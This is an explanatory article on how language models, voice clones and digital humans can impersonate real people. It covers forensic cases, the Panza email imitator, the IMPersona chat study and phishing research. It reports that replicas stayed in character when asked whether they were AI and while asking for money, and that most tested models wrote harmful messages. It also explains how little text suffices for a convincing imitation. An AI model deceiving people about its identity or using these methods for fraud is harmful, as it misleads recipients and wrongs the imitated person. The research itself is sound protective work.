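# Impersonating Real People with Language Models: Cloned Writing Style, Cloned Voices and Digital Humans

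## What it takes to pass as another person

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Given some of a person's writing, it can continue in their style. Combined with synthetic speech or an animated face, it can hold a conversation as them. People use such imitations for fraud and harassment, but also to answer their own email, to question a chatbot that imitates a philosopher, or to talk with a program that replies like a dead parent. The source person is the real individual whose style, voice or likeness the program copies. The recipient is whoever gets the message or call, and may believe it is genuine. A replica is a system built to write, speak or appear as one particular source person.

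People impersonated others in writing long before language models existed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) traces the practice from medieval political forgeries and literary hoaxes to murderers who sent text messages from their victims' phones. Those impostors had to imitate the other person's writing themselves. A language model does much of this work and may need only a few of the person's messages as examples.

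### The Starbuck emails

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie in April 2010. He left the country within a month and spent the next 31 months travelling through 32 countries. He wrote to Debbie's family as Debbie, using her own email account, so they believed the couple were travelling together. According to a Daily Mail report in the NZ Herald, he knew her passwords because he had set up an online account for her, and he spent almost £65,000 of her money. Her sister said the family had been "living with the illusion that she was alive and happy". Police found that Debbie's passport had expired and that money had moved from her account to his, and they arrested him at Heathrow when he flew in from Brazil. He admitted the murder, and Nottingham Crown Court jailed him for 30 years in May 2013, as the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association noted in *Killer* (2013).

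Linguists also examined the emails. Jack Grieve, one of the two analysts on the case, describes the findings with Roemling in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Roemling and Grieve, 2024). Debbie used many semicolons in the emails that were certainly hers, while Jamie used few in his. The disputed emails had even more semicolons than Debbie's, so by count alone they resembled neither writer's. But the semicolons appeared in the grammatical positions where Jamie used them, which differed from Debbie's. The analysts concluded that Jamie had noticed how often Debbie used semicolons and deliberately used more to imitate her, overshooting her rate, but hadn't noticed where she placed them. Roemling and Grieve give no counts, so the size of the overshoot is unclear from their account.

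An analyst who expects to find the husband's writing habits may well find them. Grant and Grieve (2022) explain in *The Starbuck Case* that they split the job for this reason. Grant wrote the expert report, Grieve did the analysis, and they restricted which texts Grieve saw. They think this reduces the risk of unconscious bias, but they doubt that anything removes it.

To keep the deception going, Starbuck had to imitate Debbie's writing style well enough that nobody became suspicious. He also needed personal knowledge, such as names, family history and what she had last told her sister, and as her husband he had plenty of it. Finally, he needed a believable channel, and her own email account gave recipients reason to trust that the messages came from her. He did not have to imitate her voice or face over email, but he would have needed her voice on a phone call and both on a video call.

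The case can't show how much each of these contributed, but it does suggest that style mattered less to the recipients than to the linguists. The semicolons were wrong, and the family had years of Debbie's real emails to compare them with, yet they were deceived for nearly three years. The emails came from the right address and told a plausible story, and relatives reading holiday news don't analyze punctuation. Starbuck evidently still thought the style worth copying, and a glaring mismatch might have made the family doubt the address and the story too.

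### Idiolect, and how much of it a few messages show

Linguists use the word idiolect for the habits of wording, spelling and punctuation that mark one person's language. The term goes back to Bernard Bloch in 1948 and Charles Hockett in 1958. Malcolm Coulthard later gave forensic linguists their standard statement of the idea, that every native speaker has a distinct version of the language, which shows in the choices they make in texts.

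In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (2022), Grant doubts that casework needs such a strong claim. An analyst who wanted to pick one writer out of a whole population would have to show that nobody else shares that writer's set of habits, but deciding between a husband and a wife only requires that the two write differently. Coulthard took this narrower approach after the murder of Jenny Nicholl in 2005. Nicholl texted "my" and "myself", while her killer, David Hodgson, wrote "me" and "meself". The later messages from her phone fit his style and not her earlier one. Grant and two colleagues built a similarity measure that gave the same answer, as Grant reported in *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers*.

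The fullest published figures come from another murder. Christopher Birks killed his wife Amanda in Stoke-on-Trent in January 2009, set fire to their home, and texted friends, relatives and himself from her phone to try to disguise when and how she had died. *TXT 4N6* (Grant, 2013) compared 165 earlier messages from Amanda's phone with 203 of Christopher's. From 154 initial features, Grant dropped the rare ones and kept the 18 that one spouse used in at least twice as many messages as the other.

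| Habit | Christopher (203 messages) | Amanda (165 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 87 | 5 |
| "2" for "to", joined to the next word | 58 | 0 |
| "wiv" for "with" | 15 | 0 |
| "t" for "the" | 1 | 15 |
| "ad" for "had" | 0 | 13 |

Many of the messages sent from Amanda's phone on the day she died had Christopher's commas and his joined-up digits, and some had "wiv". Others had none of the eighteen features, or a mixture. Grant searched ten messages from each of 500 other texters and found nobody who used either spouse's full set. Even so, he would tell the court only that Christopher was more likely than Amanda to have written the disputed texts.

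Those counts also indicate what an imitator can learn from a small sample of the source person's text or recordings. If five of Christopher's 203 messages are picked at random, the chance that at least one contains a comma is about 94 per cent, but the chance that at least one contains "wiv" is only about a third. So even a good imitator with a handful of messages will usually see a person's most frequent habits but miss most of the rarer ones. A recipient may never notice that the rarer habits are missing, though an analyst with 200 messages for comparison might.

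Frequency is only part of the difficulty, since some habits are hard to see even in a large sample. Grant and Nicci MacLeod suggested that writers notice spelling and punctuation more readily than how someone opens a conversation, changes the subject or takes turns, and that impostors therefore tend to give themselves away in the less visible habits. Starbuck made a similar mistake with punctuation when he noticed how many semicolons there were but not what they were for. People also write differently to different readers, so an imitator who has only someone's work emails has to guess how they text their sister.

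### Three ways to make a model imitate someone

Suppose a woman called Ruth wants her phone to answer her brother, who has invited her to lunch on Sunday.

The simplest method is prompting with examples. Ruth's software puts the invitation and five of her old messages into the model's instructions, and asks for a reply in the same style. This doesn't change the model itself, which continues the pattern in the messages. The reply is therefore short and in lower case, with "ta" for "thanks", as Ruth would write it. But it may also accept the invitation even though Ruth is working that Sunday, because none of the five messages mentions that she works every other Sunday.

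Retrieval fills that gap by searching a store of Ruth's past messages. The software converts each message into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar things. When the invitation arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the stored messages with the closest numbers and adds them to the model's input. One of them is last month's complaint about Sunday shifts, so the model now declines the invitation for the right reason. Retrieval mostly adds personal knowledge, though the messages it finds can also serve as examples of style.

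In fine-tuning, the developer changes the model itself by training it further on Ruth's own texts. The model predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with what Ruth wrote and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The program repeats this many times. Afterwards the model reproduces her habits without any examples in the instructions, including some that nobody would have thought to list. For example, Ruth never refuses an invitation outright, but proposes another day first and then mentions the problem. The model can pick that up if the training texts contain enough of her refusals. Fine-tuning is a poor way to give the model facts, because the model may blur them or invent new ones, so developers often combine it with retrieval.

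Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, treat prompting as an attacker's most likely method, because anyone with a chatbot account can do it, while fine-tuning takes substantial data and resources. Gupta and Ishihara also assume that wrongdoers prefer prompting. This assumption is reasonable for casual misuse but weaker for someone with a strong motive and an archive of the victim's messages, which is roughly what a husband like Starbuck would have had.

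As Zeng and Nini point out, a model's original training text may already include a celebrity's writing. A successful imitation of a novelist or a politician is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would imitate a private individual, for whom it has only the material somebody gives it.

### Adding a voice and a face

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Developers first train a speech model on transcribed recordings of many speakers, so that it learns how written words sound in different voices. Software then reduces a recording of the source person to a list of numbers representing features such as pitch and timbre, which the speech model uses to read any new text in that person's voice. Other systems divide sound into small coded units and continue the source person's recording unit by unit, much as a language model continues a text. Seconds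 of recording can be enough because the model has already learned most of what voices have in common from other speakers, whereas older speech synthesis needed hours of studio recording. In an automated call, one program transcribes what the recipient says, a language model writes the reply, and the clone speaks it, though some newer models take in and produce sound directly. A fraudster can also work without a language model, by typing the script or by talking into software that converts one voice into another. When a language model does write the replies, a call can sound exactly like someone but use phrasing they never would, because the clone reproduces only their voice.

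A digital human is a conversational replica or invented character with a face and a voice. It adds one more stage to the same chain. From photographs or video of the source person, developers make either a three-dimensional model of the head or a neural network that generates video frames of it. An animation program then uses the audio of each reply to generate matching mouth shapes, blinks and head movements, quickly enough to avoid a long pause. The language model writes the replies, usually using a written description of the person's character and a store of documents to retrieve from. If a digital human gets the name of the source person's brother wrong, the error comes from the language model or the material it was given, and better animation won't fix it. A live face swap looks similar on screen, but a human impostor does the talking.

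An impostor also needs a channel for reaching the target. Starbuck had the passwords, but an impostor without access to the source person's account or telephone number has to take one over, fake one, or explain why the message comes from a new one.

### Whether the recipient knows, and whether the source person agreed

The same replica can be harmless or cruel depending on whether the recipient knows it is an imitation and whether the person imitated agreed to it. The first condition protects the recipient and the second protects the person imitated, and either can be met without the other.

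A philosopher might let colleagues build a chatbot from his books, with a notice telling visitors that a program is answering. A comedy site might offer a clearly labelled chatbot of a serving politician who never gave permission. If Ruth lets her phone answer her brother and doesn't tell him, she has agreed to the imitation but he is deceived. The lunch arrangements may be accurate, but he thinks his sister wrote to him. Debbie hadn't agreed to Starbuck's emails, and her family didn't know that she hadn't written them.

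In real cases, disclosure and consent are often incomplete. If a website labels a recording as an imitation and someone forwards it without the label, the next recipient may not know it is one. A person who agreed to one use of their voice has not agreed to every other use, and people who have died cannot agree to new ones.

An impersonation can be lawful even if the recipients don't know about it and the person impersonated hasn't agreed to it. Grant and MacLeod give examples from British policing in *Assuming Identities Online* (2016). When an adult has been grooming a child over the internet, and the child is now safe, an officer can get authority to take over the child's online identity and continue the conversation until police can arrest the offender. After an arrest, an officer may take over the offender's identity, whether or not he agrees, to reach the people he was in contact with.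 This work takes practice. In *go on cam but dnt be dirty*, MacLeod and Grant studied trainee officers trying to pass as a particular teenage girl, the victim in a closed case, and compared their attempts with her real chat logs.

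## An email imitator trained on about 75 messages

A developer can make a language model imitate someone's writing by training it on that person's old messages. *Panza* (Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that does this with email, drafting its user's messages from short instructions. It runs on the user's own computer, because people may not want to upload a whole mail archive to a company. The developers, most of them at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, meant it as a convenience, but they also found that fewer than 100 emails were enough for a convincing imitation, and they published that finding as a warning.

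### Training pairs made from old emails

A mail archive contains emails but not the instructions an assistant would have needed to write them. Panza uses an ordinary language model to read each email the user sent and write an instruction that could have produced it. In one example, David told Cheryl that the proposal looked good and that they might discuss it in more detail the next day. The model turned this into an instruction to write to Cheryl, approve of the proposal and suggest a fuller discussion the following day. Köksal and colleagues devised this technique, called Reverse Instructions, in 2023 to make general training data from ordinary documents.

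The developers then fine-tune a model on the pairs, so that it learns to answer the instruction about Cheryl with David's email. Because the instruction already contains the facts, the model mostly has to learn David's style, including how he greets people, how much he writes and how he signs off. David can then give it a new instruction and get an email like one he might have written.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024 for anyone to download and alter. It is small enough for a good home computer. Two other small open models, Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, gave similar results. Panza can retrieve the user's old emails on similar subjects while it writes. At first this made the drafts less accurate, probably because the model copied too much from the old emails. The developers then included retrieved emails in the training so the model could learn when to ignore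 them.

The developers had emails from five volunteers and four employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails a federal regulator had made public. Each person's archive held between 150 and 742 emails. The developers trained on 80 per cent of each archive and kept the rest for testing.

### One score for wording and one for style

In each test, the developers gave the model the instruction for an email it had never seen, then compared its draft with the person's actual email using two main scores.

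BLEU, which researchers first used for machine translation, measures how many word sequences two texts share. It calculates the fraction of single words in the draft that match the real email, and the same fraction for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of their product, with a deduction if the draft is too short. Suppose the real email reads "see you at the station on Friday" and the draft reads "see you at the office on Friday". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four four-word runs, so one wrong word lowers BLEU from 1 to about 0.49. An email assistant has to improvise far more than one word, so the fine-tuned models' scores, roughly 0.16 to 0.35, aren't as poor as they look.

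The MAUVE score (*MAUVE*, 2021) compares two whole bodies of text. Software turns each text into numbers, as in retrieval, and groups similar texts together. The score is close to 1 when genuine and generated emails fall into the groups in similar proportions. It drops towards 0 as more emails of one kind fall into groups where the other kind is rare.

Iofinova (2026), in *On the Utility and Effects of Efficiency in Artificial Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that incorporates the Panza work, reports scores for models imitating five people, each tested against all five people's mail. On MAUVE, each model scored between 0.59 and 1.00 against mail from the person it imitated, and at most 0.15 against anyone else's. BLEU barely changed from one model to another. BLEU therefore mostly reflects whether a draft has the right content, while MAUVE reflects whose style it is in.

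Both scores have limits. The developers removed punctuation before computing BLEU, so a model could misplace every semicolon, as Starbuck did, without lowering its score. MAUVE evaluates a whole set of emails, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular one would pass. The test sets were also small for MAUVE, with only about 30 to 150 emails per person. To check whether the scores matched a reader's judgment, the developers had the man who donated the David archive rate the output of eight versions of his model. The two versions that scored high on both measures averaged 2.6 out of 3, but he was rating how useful the drafts were to him, not whether they would fool his friends.

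### Why fine-tuning beat a stronger model

For two of the volunteers, the developers also gave the person's entire training archive to GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, and prompted it to write the test emails. GPT-4o's BLEU scores were 0.24 and 0.19, not far behind Panza's 0.31 and 0.22, but its MAUVE scores were 0.009 and 0.004, against Panza's 0.96 and 0.93. So GPT-4o conveyed much of the right content but did not write like either volunteer, even with hundreds of that person's emails as examples.

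The developers didn't test why. A likely explanation is that a model already trained as a helpful assistant has a strong style of its own. When they asked the unmodified Llama model to arrange a meeting, it opened with "I hope this email finds you well" and went on for a long paragraph, whereas the versions trained on particular people wrote a few short sentences. Fine-tuning changes the model's style, whereas a model given only examples has to override that style in every reply.

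Other researchers have met the same obstacle. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Horvitz and colleagues in which a small model, specially trained on what distinguishes authors, beat GPT-4 at imitating individual users from a few texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on the published work of 30 living authors, pairing each passage with a description of it, much as Panza does. The fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as prompting.

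GPT-4o may have failed less completely than its near-zero score suggests. Kay's model also scores near zero against Sara's mail, even though it writes ordinary emails. The developers never showed GPT-4o's drafts to anyone who knew the two volunteers. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and they may be better at dropping their default style when shown what to write instead.

### From 25 emails to the full archive

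To find out how few emails were enough, the developers trained models for seven of the nine people on samples of 25 to 150 emails. They reported each score as a percentage of the score from that person's full training set. With 25 emails, BLEU reached about 90 per cent of the full-set score and MAUVE about 85 per cent. Without fine-tuning, MAUVE was close to zero. By 75 to 100 emails, BLEU had essentially matched the full-set score, while MAUVE was still rising slowly.

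The curve probably makes small samples look somewhat better than they are. For three of the seven people, the full training set was only about 120 to 170 emails, so a model trained on 100 had already seen most of it and was unlikely to do much worse than one trained on the full set. The four Enron archives, with around 370 to 590 training emails each, are a better test, but the published curve averages all seven people. The small training sets are less likely to explain the steep rise from zero to 25 emails. That rise fits the Birks text messages, where a handful would usually have shown the most common habits.

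### Whether acquaintances believed the emails

The developers then tested the 75-email models on acquaintances familiar with the authors' writing. Each author trained two models on their own mail, one on most of the archive and one on 75 emails picked at random. An acquaintance of each author judged 20 emails, five from each of four sources. The developers told the raters that a computer had written some of the emails, but not how many, and asked them to label each one suspicious or credible.

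| Origin of the emails | Raters found suspicious | Share judged credible |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 6 of 25 | 76% |
| Model trained on most of the archive | 7 of 25 | 72% |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 8 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B with no training on the author | 16 of 25 | 36% |

The raters knew that some of the emails were imitations, and they rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones too. People reading their ordinary mail would presumably be less suspicious, so in that respect the test made it harder for an imitation to pass as genuine.

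In another respect the test was easy for the models, because it tested style and supplied the personal knowledge. Their instructions summarised emails the author had really sent, so every imitation mentioned the right people and plausible plans. An impostor would have to find or invent that content. The output could also be cleaned up before the raters saw it, and nobody could write back with a question.

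The test was also very small. The 75-email models scored within two emails of the genuine ones, and with 17 successes in 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 83 per cent. Results varied widely between individual authors. One rater rejected all five emails from the full-archive model and three of the five from the 75-email one, while another accepted all ten. The number of raters is unclear, because the description mentions three pairs of volunteers, two of which were the same two people swapping roles, but the results list five authors. The gap between the trained models and plain Llama is wider and easier to believe, and it suggests that readers who know someone notice when an email sounds like a generic assistant.

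A second study tested whether people could tell one imitation from another. In three trials, groups of four acquaintances tried to match emails to four models. Two of the models imitated members of the group, one imitated Jeff from Enron, whom nobody knew, and one was plain Llama with retrieval. Participants identified the two members' models about 64 per cent of the time. The developers compare this with 25 per cent for guessing, but anyone who could rule out Jeff and Llama had only two options, so 50 per cent is a fairer baseline. In the third trial, the scores for the two members were 54 and 45 per cent. Friends and colleagues may well write alike, so a model that imitates how a whole office writes could pass for several people in it.

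### What a small sample changes

Three of Panza's developers, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, drew on these results in *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025). They argue that inexpensive imitation from small samples changes who can be imitated and who can be an attacker.

Earlier imitators needed a lot of text, which made famous people easier to imitate. In 2016 a researcher at MIT built a bot that imitated Donald Trump's tweets, but its output was mostly incoherent and nobody could control what it said. If 75 emails are enough, almost anyone who uses email for work has written enough to be imitated. The emails don't have to be public, since anyone who has corresponded with a person for a year or two may already have 75 of their messages.

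That turns acquaintances into possible attackers. A former partner or a resentful colleague has the messages, and probably some of the personal knowledge that the Panza study gave its models. Such a person may want to hurt the victim rather than make money. Iofinova and colleagues describe someone who sends a rude resignation to the victim's employer, or confessions of lying and stealing to the victim's friends. In the thesis, Iofinova adds that the attacker doesn't need the victim's account and could fill a fake social media profile with posts in the victim's style.

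Strangers can get samples from stolen mail. Iofinova and colleagues point to the theft of emails from Sony Pictures, which exposed actors and executives, and to the Vice Society attacks on schools and public bodies. Thieves once had to search such an archive for secrets or passwords, but now that a small sample is enough to imitate someone, the ordinary messages are useful too. Criminals can train on stolen mail, while researchers mostly can't for ethical and legal reasons, so published results may underestimate what is possible. In some of the paper's own examples, which come close to this situation, Panza models write harmful emails in the styles of Jeff and Kay, whose mail became public because of where they worked.

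Fine-tuning takes at most a few hours on a graphics card that cost around $1,200, and it can also be done on a free online service. An ordinary laptop can then write an email in seconds. Panza runs on the user's own computer to protect their privacy, but this also means that no company sees what an attacker asks it to write. A company might not have refused the request anyway. Of five models from 2024 that the same researchers tried, only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku showed meaningful resistance to writing harmful messages.

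The main criminal use they have in mind is phishing, in which a fraudulent message tricks its recipient into sending money, giving up a password or opening a harmful link. In spear phishing, the fraudster tailors the message to one recipient. A model like Panza would also let the fraudster pose as someone the recipient knows by writing in that person's style.

Such a fraud wrongs both the recipient, who may lose money, and the person whose writing style it imitates. Iofinova and colleagues hold that people may legitimately object on moral grounds to having their style used like this, whether or not the trick works. Identity fraud already had second victims, such as Debbie Starbuck, but an email that pretends to come from a bank wrongs no particular private individual in this way. If fraudsters switch from imitating banks to imitating recipients' friends, every message they send will wrong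 the person it imitates, even if the recipient deletes it unread.

A colleague or relative can easily collect 75 of someone's messages, but a stranger without a stolen archive may not find that much private text. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* still describes imitation from a handful of texts as hard, and notes that a newly encountered author has no history to fine-tune on. Iofinova suggests in the thesis that an attacker might get around this by training one model on many people who write alike and using it for anyone who resembles them. Nobody has established that this works. If it did, the attacker would need only enough of a person's writing to choose the right group.

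### How much the style adds to a fraud

These results don't show that imitating the sender's style makes a fraud more likely to succeed. The Panza raters judged whether an email sounded like its author, but nobody asked them for money. Someone can believe that a friend wrote an email and still refuse the request in it.

Phishing experiments suggest that fraudsters can succeed without imitating anyone's writing style. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) sent emails to 101 people. Generic scam messages got 12 per cent of recipients to click, while messages that language models had written for the individual recipient got 54 per cent, the same as messages by human experts. With a click rate that high, a familiar style has less room to raise it, although a click is a smaller commitment than a bank transfer. A later study, *Engineered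 Persuasion* (2026), had GPT-4o write the messages and asked participants whether they would click. Participants said yes to 31 per cent of messages from a department, 35 per cent from a named person, and 47 per cent when the named person also mentioned one of the participant's real colleagues, which takes personal knowledge but no imitation of anyone's prose. Those messages were also the most heavily personalised in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of the colleague's name.

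The best evidence that style matters is probably the Panza result for plain Llama. Raters found its emails suspicious twice as often as those from the 75-email models, although the content was similar. Perhaps a matching style only removes a reason to check, rather than persuading anyone. It may also make software less likely to flag an email. Iofinova put a few emails through a commercial detector of AI-written text, which rated plain Llama's versions 100 per cent AI-generated and the imitations of Jeff and Kay 0 per cent. A direct test would send people the same request from the same apparent friend, either in the friend's style or in a generic one, and count how many complied. Neither the Panza studies nor these phishing experiments did that.

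Iofinova and colleagues accept that more research must measure what personalised style adds to an attack, but they argue that the threat is credible enough to act on now. They also say that some of the protections they propose would help against ordinary fraud, and that the imitated person is a victim with few options for recourse. The threat's credibility is a reasonable argument for precautions that take little effort, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. The argument about the imitated person is stronger because it doesn't depend on how many recipients fall for the message. However, a stranger who writes to someone's friends in that person's name wrongs them whatever the style. A good imitation may make it harder for the person to convince those friends afterwards that they didn't write the message, but no one has measured that either.

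Another objection is that digital signatures already offer a remedy. The sender's device attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the recipient's software checks it, so the recipient doesn't have to rely on style to tell who wrote a message. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also recommend wider use of digital signatures. Iofinova and colleagues agree that they help, but note that few people have adopted them and that they offer little protection against an attacker with access to the victim's devices. Starbuck, for example, had his wife's passwords and would probably have had her signing key as well.

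## Chatbots that talk to the imitated person's friends and family

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested chat imitations of 12 people at Princeton University, with 114 participants who knew them. Unlike the acquaintances who judged Panza's emails, these participants could reply. They could ask a follow-up question, make a joke or mention something that happened the day before, and the imitator had only seconds to respond.

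### Three-minute chats

Each participant typed for three minutes with a partner who was either the real person or a replica. The participant then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), gave reasons, and learned which it was before starting the next chat. Participants knew what the study was about. Shi and colleagues asked them to talk naturally but didn't stop them from setting traps. The experiment produced more than 1,000 chats.

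Each chat opened with one of 120 topics. Some, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, required little personal knowledge and mostly tested style. Others, such as a favourite holiday, required facts about the source person's life. The division is rough, since a friend discussing pizza can bring up a meal they once had with the source person.

Instant replies would reveal that a program was answering, so the researchers matched each replica's delays to the source person's typing speed and added random pauses to simulate thinking.

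### Style from old replies, facts from a memory

Three of the models were large commercial ones from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers prompted these models with an example, one real conversation of 15 to 38 messages that they had picked by hand as typical of the source person.

The fourth was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024 that is closely related to the one used in Panza. The researchers fine-tuned it on the source persons' message histories, which cost less than $5 in computing. Chat logs suit this better than email archives because they already include the message that prompted each reply, so nobody has to invent an instruction. The researchers treated a silence of more than six hours as the end of a conversation and discarded repetitive or one-sided exchanges. In training, the model received a conversation up to some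 point and learned to produce the source person's actual next reply. They trained separate versions on 500 replies, 4,000 replies, and all the usable replies, which averaged about 13,000 per person.

When a replica needed personal facts, ordinary retrieval often returned scattered or outdated messages without enough context to make sense of them. Shi and colleagues therefore organised each person's history into three levels. A language model first summarises past conversations as short records of what happened. It then merges records that are linked by time or cause, so that several chats about getting to one quiz tournament, say, become a single memory of that tournament. Finally, it groups those memories into themes. One theme in the paper is competitive quiz bowl between 2018 and 2020, which covers separate memories of tournaments and of the team.

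During a chat, a second program has access to the full list of themes. If the friend mentions a trivia night, the program selects the quiz theme, reads the memories filed under it, searches for similar ones, and passes a short summary to the replica. If the memories it fetched for an earlier message still cover the conversation, it skips the search.

### How often a replica passed

| Partner | Source of personal facts | Share of chats in which the partner passed as human |
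|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Three-level memory | 5.41% ± 2.15 |
| o1, prompted | Three-level memory | 12.50% ± 3.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Three-level memory | 25.00% ± 3.95 |
| Llama, 500 replies | Three-level memory | 25.43% ± 4.48 |
| Llama, 4,000 replies | Three-level memory | 35.14% ± 4.53 |
| Llama, all replies | None | 42.11% ± 4.62 |
| Llama, all replies | Simple search | 40.81% ± 6.79 |
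| Llama, all replies | Three-level memory | 44.44% ± 4.78 |
| The real person | Their own memory | 70.53% ± 2.70 |

The figure after each ± sign is the standard error, which is roughly how much the percentage would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test with new chats.

More of the source person's text clearly helped. Among the three Llama versions with the three-level memory, the pass rate rose from 25 to 35 to 44 per cent. The 19-point gap between the lowest and highest rates is nearly three times its standard error.

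The experiment doesn't show that the three-level memory raised the pass rate. With all the replies and no memory, Llama passed in 42.11 per cent of chats. With the memory, the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.7. Memory may have helped with some topics and hurt with others. The average rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on personal topics and fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on style topics, but both changes are less than twice their standard errors. Shi and colleagues noticed that the replicas sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong, which would explain a drop in the style ratings.

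Shi and colleagues stress that 500 examples could be enough to beat the best prompted model, Claude. The margin was 0.43 of a percentage point, so it's fairer to call the result a draw, which is still notable for a model that fits on a home computer. That version may also have had more than 500 replies to work from. The researchers aimed to give all the models comparable access to personal information, so its memory probably drew on much more of the archive.

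The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is also uneven, because the prompted models saw one conversation and the fine-tuned ones saw at least 500 replies. But in the Panza study, GPT-4o had people's whole training archives and still didn't write like them. The complaints here were similar. GPT-4o and o1 wrote overly polished, professional messages, and Claude picked up abbreviations and emojis but was too enthusiastic about everything. The fine-tuned replicas instead changed the subject or reversed an opinion in the middle of a conversation.

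Friends overlooked doubtful or contradictory claims if the style was right. One replica without memory told a friend that it had once bought a 4K camera and used to take photographs. The friend couldn't remember any interest in photography, but rated it 6 out of 7 because the messages sounded like the person. Another replica got a 7 despite writing in the same reply that it had skipped a huge number of classes and that it had skipped none. Debbie Starbuck's family, by contrast, accepted the wrong punctuation because the story fitted.

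The real people failed to convince participants almost 30 per cent of the time. Only about 28 per cent of the chats were with a real source person, and participants found out after each chat whether theirs had been, so they had good reason to expect a machine. Most participants were computer science students in their early twenties, who may be better than average at spotting AI. Some source persons had only two judges.

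### What a friend's verdict is worth

How much a friend's judgement can be trusted depends on how common impostors are. If 1,000 contacts came from real people and 1,000 from replicas as good as the best one here, friends would accept about 705 of the real people and 444 of the replicas. About 61 per cent of the 1,149 contacts they accepted would be real, compared with 50 per cent if they had decided by coin toss.

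Suppose that 1 per cent of contacts are replicas. Among 10,000 contacts, 100 would be replicas and 9,900 would be real people. The friends would reject about 56 of the replicas and about 2,918 of the real people. A rejected contact would therefore have about a 1.9 per cent chance of being a replica, compared with 1 per cent for contacts overall.

A verdict of "fake" multiplies the odds of an impostor by 55.56/29.47, or about 1.9, and a verdict of "real" multiplies the odds of a genuine contact by 70.53/44.44, or about 1.6. Both verdicts are weak evidence, so a suspicious friend has good reason to phone the person but little basis for accusing anyone. Outside the laboratory, people would raise fewer false alarms but miss more impostors, and we can't tell from the experiment which change would matter more.

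### Questions that exposed the replicas

Shi and colleagues report that participants who asked about current events consistently identified the replicas, but they give no count. In a conversation about getting together to watch football, for example, a participant could ask about the latest Super Bowl halftime show. Asking where the partner was at that moment, or what conditions were like there, also worked. The models' training text stopped at a certain date, and they had no access to information about anything that happened afterwards.

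Asking the replicas directly whether they were AI did not work, because they stayed in character and deflected the question. They would also stay in character while asking for money. Tricks for making a chatbot abandon its instructions were generally less effective, partly because participants tended to know only old or famous ones.

People who rarely texted the source person were worse at telling the replica from the real person, even if they were siblings or good friends. A brother who always phones his sister may not know whether she writes "ta" or "thanks", so he may not notice when a replica gets it wrong. The frequent texters' better performance is more impressive given that the training data came from chats with people who had consented to its use. Those people may have included some of these participants, who would then have been judging a replica that had learned how the source person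 wrote to them in particular.

### Whether newer models remove these clues

Shi and colleagues' model was ignorant of current events because of the way they set it up, although they treat this ignorance as a fundamental constraint on language models. A developer can put recent information into a model's input or connect the model to web search. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests models on questions about recent news that take several rounds of searching to answer.

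In Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, participants chatted with a human stranger and a model at the same time, then said which was human. The models' instructions included recent news stories. In 15-minute games, participants picked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as the human 59 per cent of the time. Asking about the weather was among the least effective ways to tell the model from the human.

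That result only partly applies to friends and family. A stranger can't check an answer about the weather, so any plausible one will do, but a sister may know that the source person is in Leeds and that it is raining there. Web search helps an imitator answer correctly only if the imitator has the person's location. Questions about the person's current location should therefore work better than questions about the news for detecting an imitator with web access, unless the imitator can also follow the person's posts or movements.

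Jones and Bergen's findings also differ from the Princeton study's on who detects a machine, and how. In their games, verdicts were most accurate when participants tried tricks to break the model's instructions. Few did, and it isn't clear whether the tricks worked or the more skilful participants happened to use them. Experience with chatbots made no consistent difference, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it helped. This may be because many of the Princeton replicas sounded like chatbots, which regular users would recognise, while Jones and Bergen had told their most successful models to write like a young person who uses slang.

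A friend can also ask about shared history, but programs can now search more of it. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) describes a plugin, released by OpenAI in August 2026, that lets ChatGPT search the old messages on a user's Mac, draft replies and send them. Ruth could now use it to answer her brother without special software. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request calls for it and doesn't automatically upload the history. Ruth has to approve the access, but her brother, who wrote half the conversation, isn't notified or asked. If he tests her by mentioning something they once discussed by text, the program can look it up, so he would have to ask about something they never wrote down.

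### Later tests with friends as judges

Two studies from 2026 again used judges who knew the source person, though neither repeated the Princeton design. For *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues used about 72,700 private messages from ten years of one volunteer's life to build five replicas from Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model released in 2024. Seven friends who had all known the volunteer for at least three years saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed in with the five imitations, and ranked all six by plausibility. They ranked the real answer first more often than any single imitation.

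Five strangers who had read only a basic profile significantly preferred a replica with a memory but no fine-tuning to the volunteer, although friends ranked replicas of that kind lowest. It seems that a fluent, agreeable answer is enough to persuade a stranger but sounds generic to a friend.

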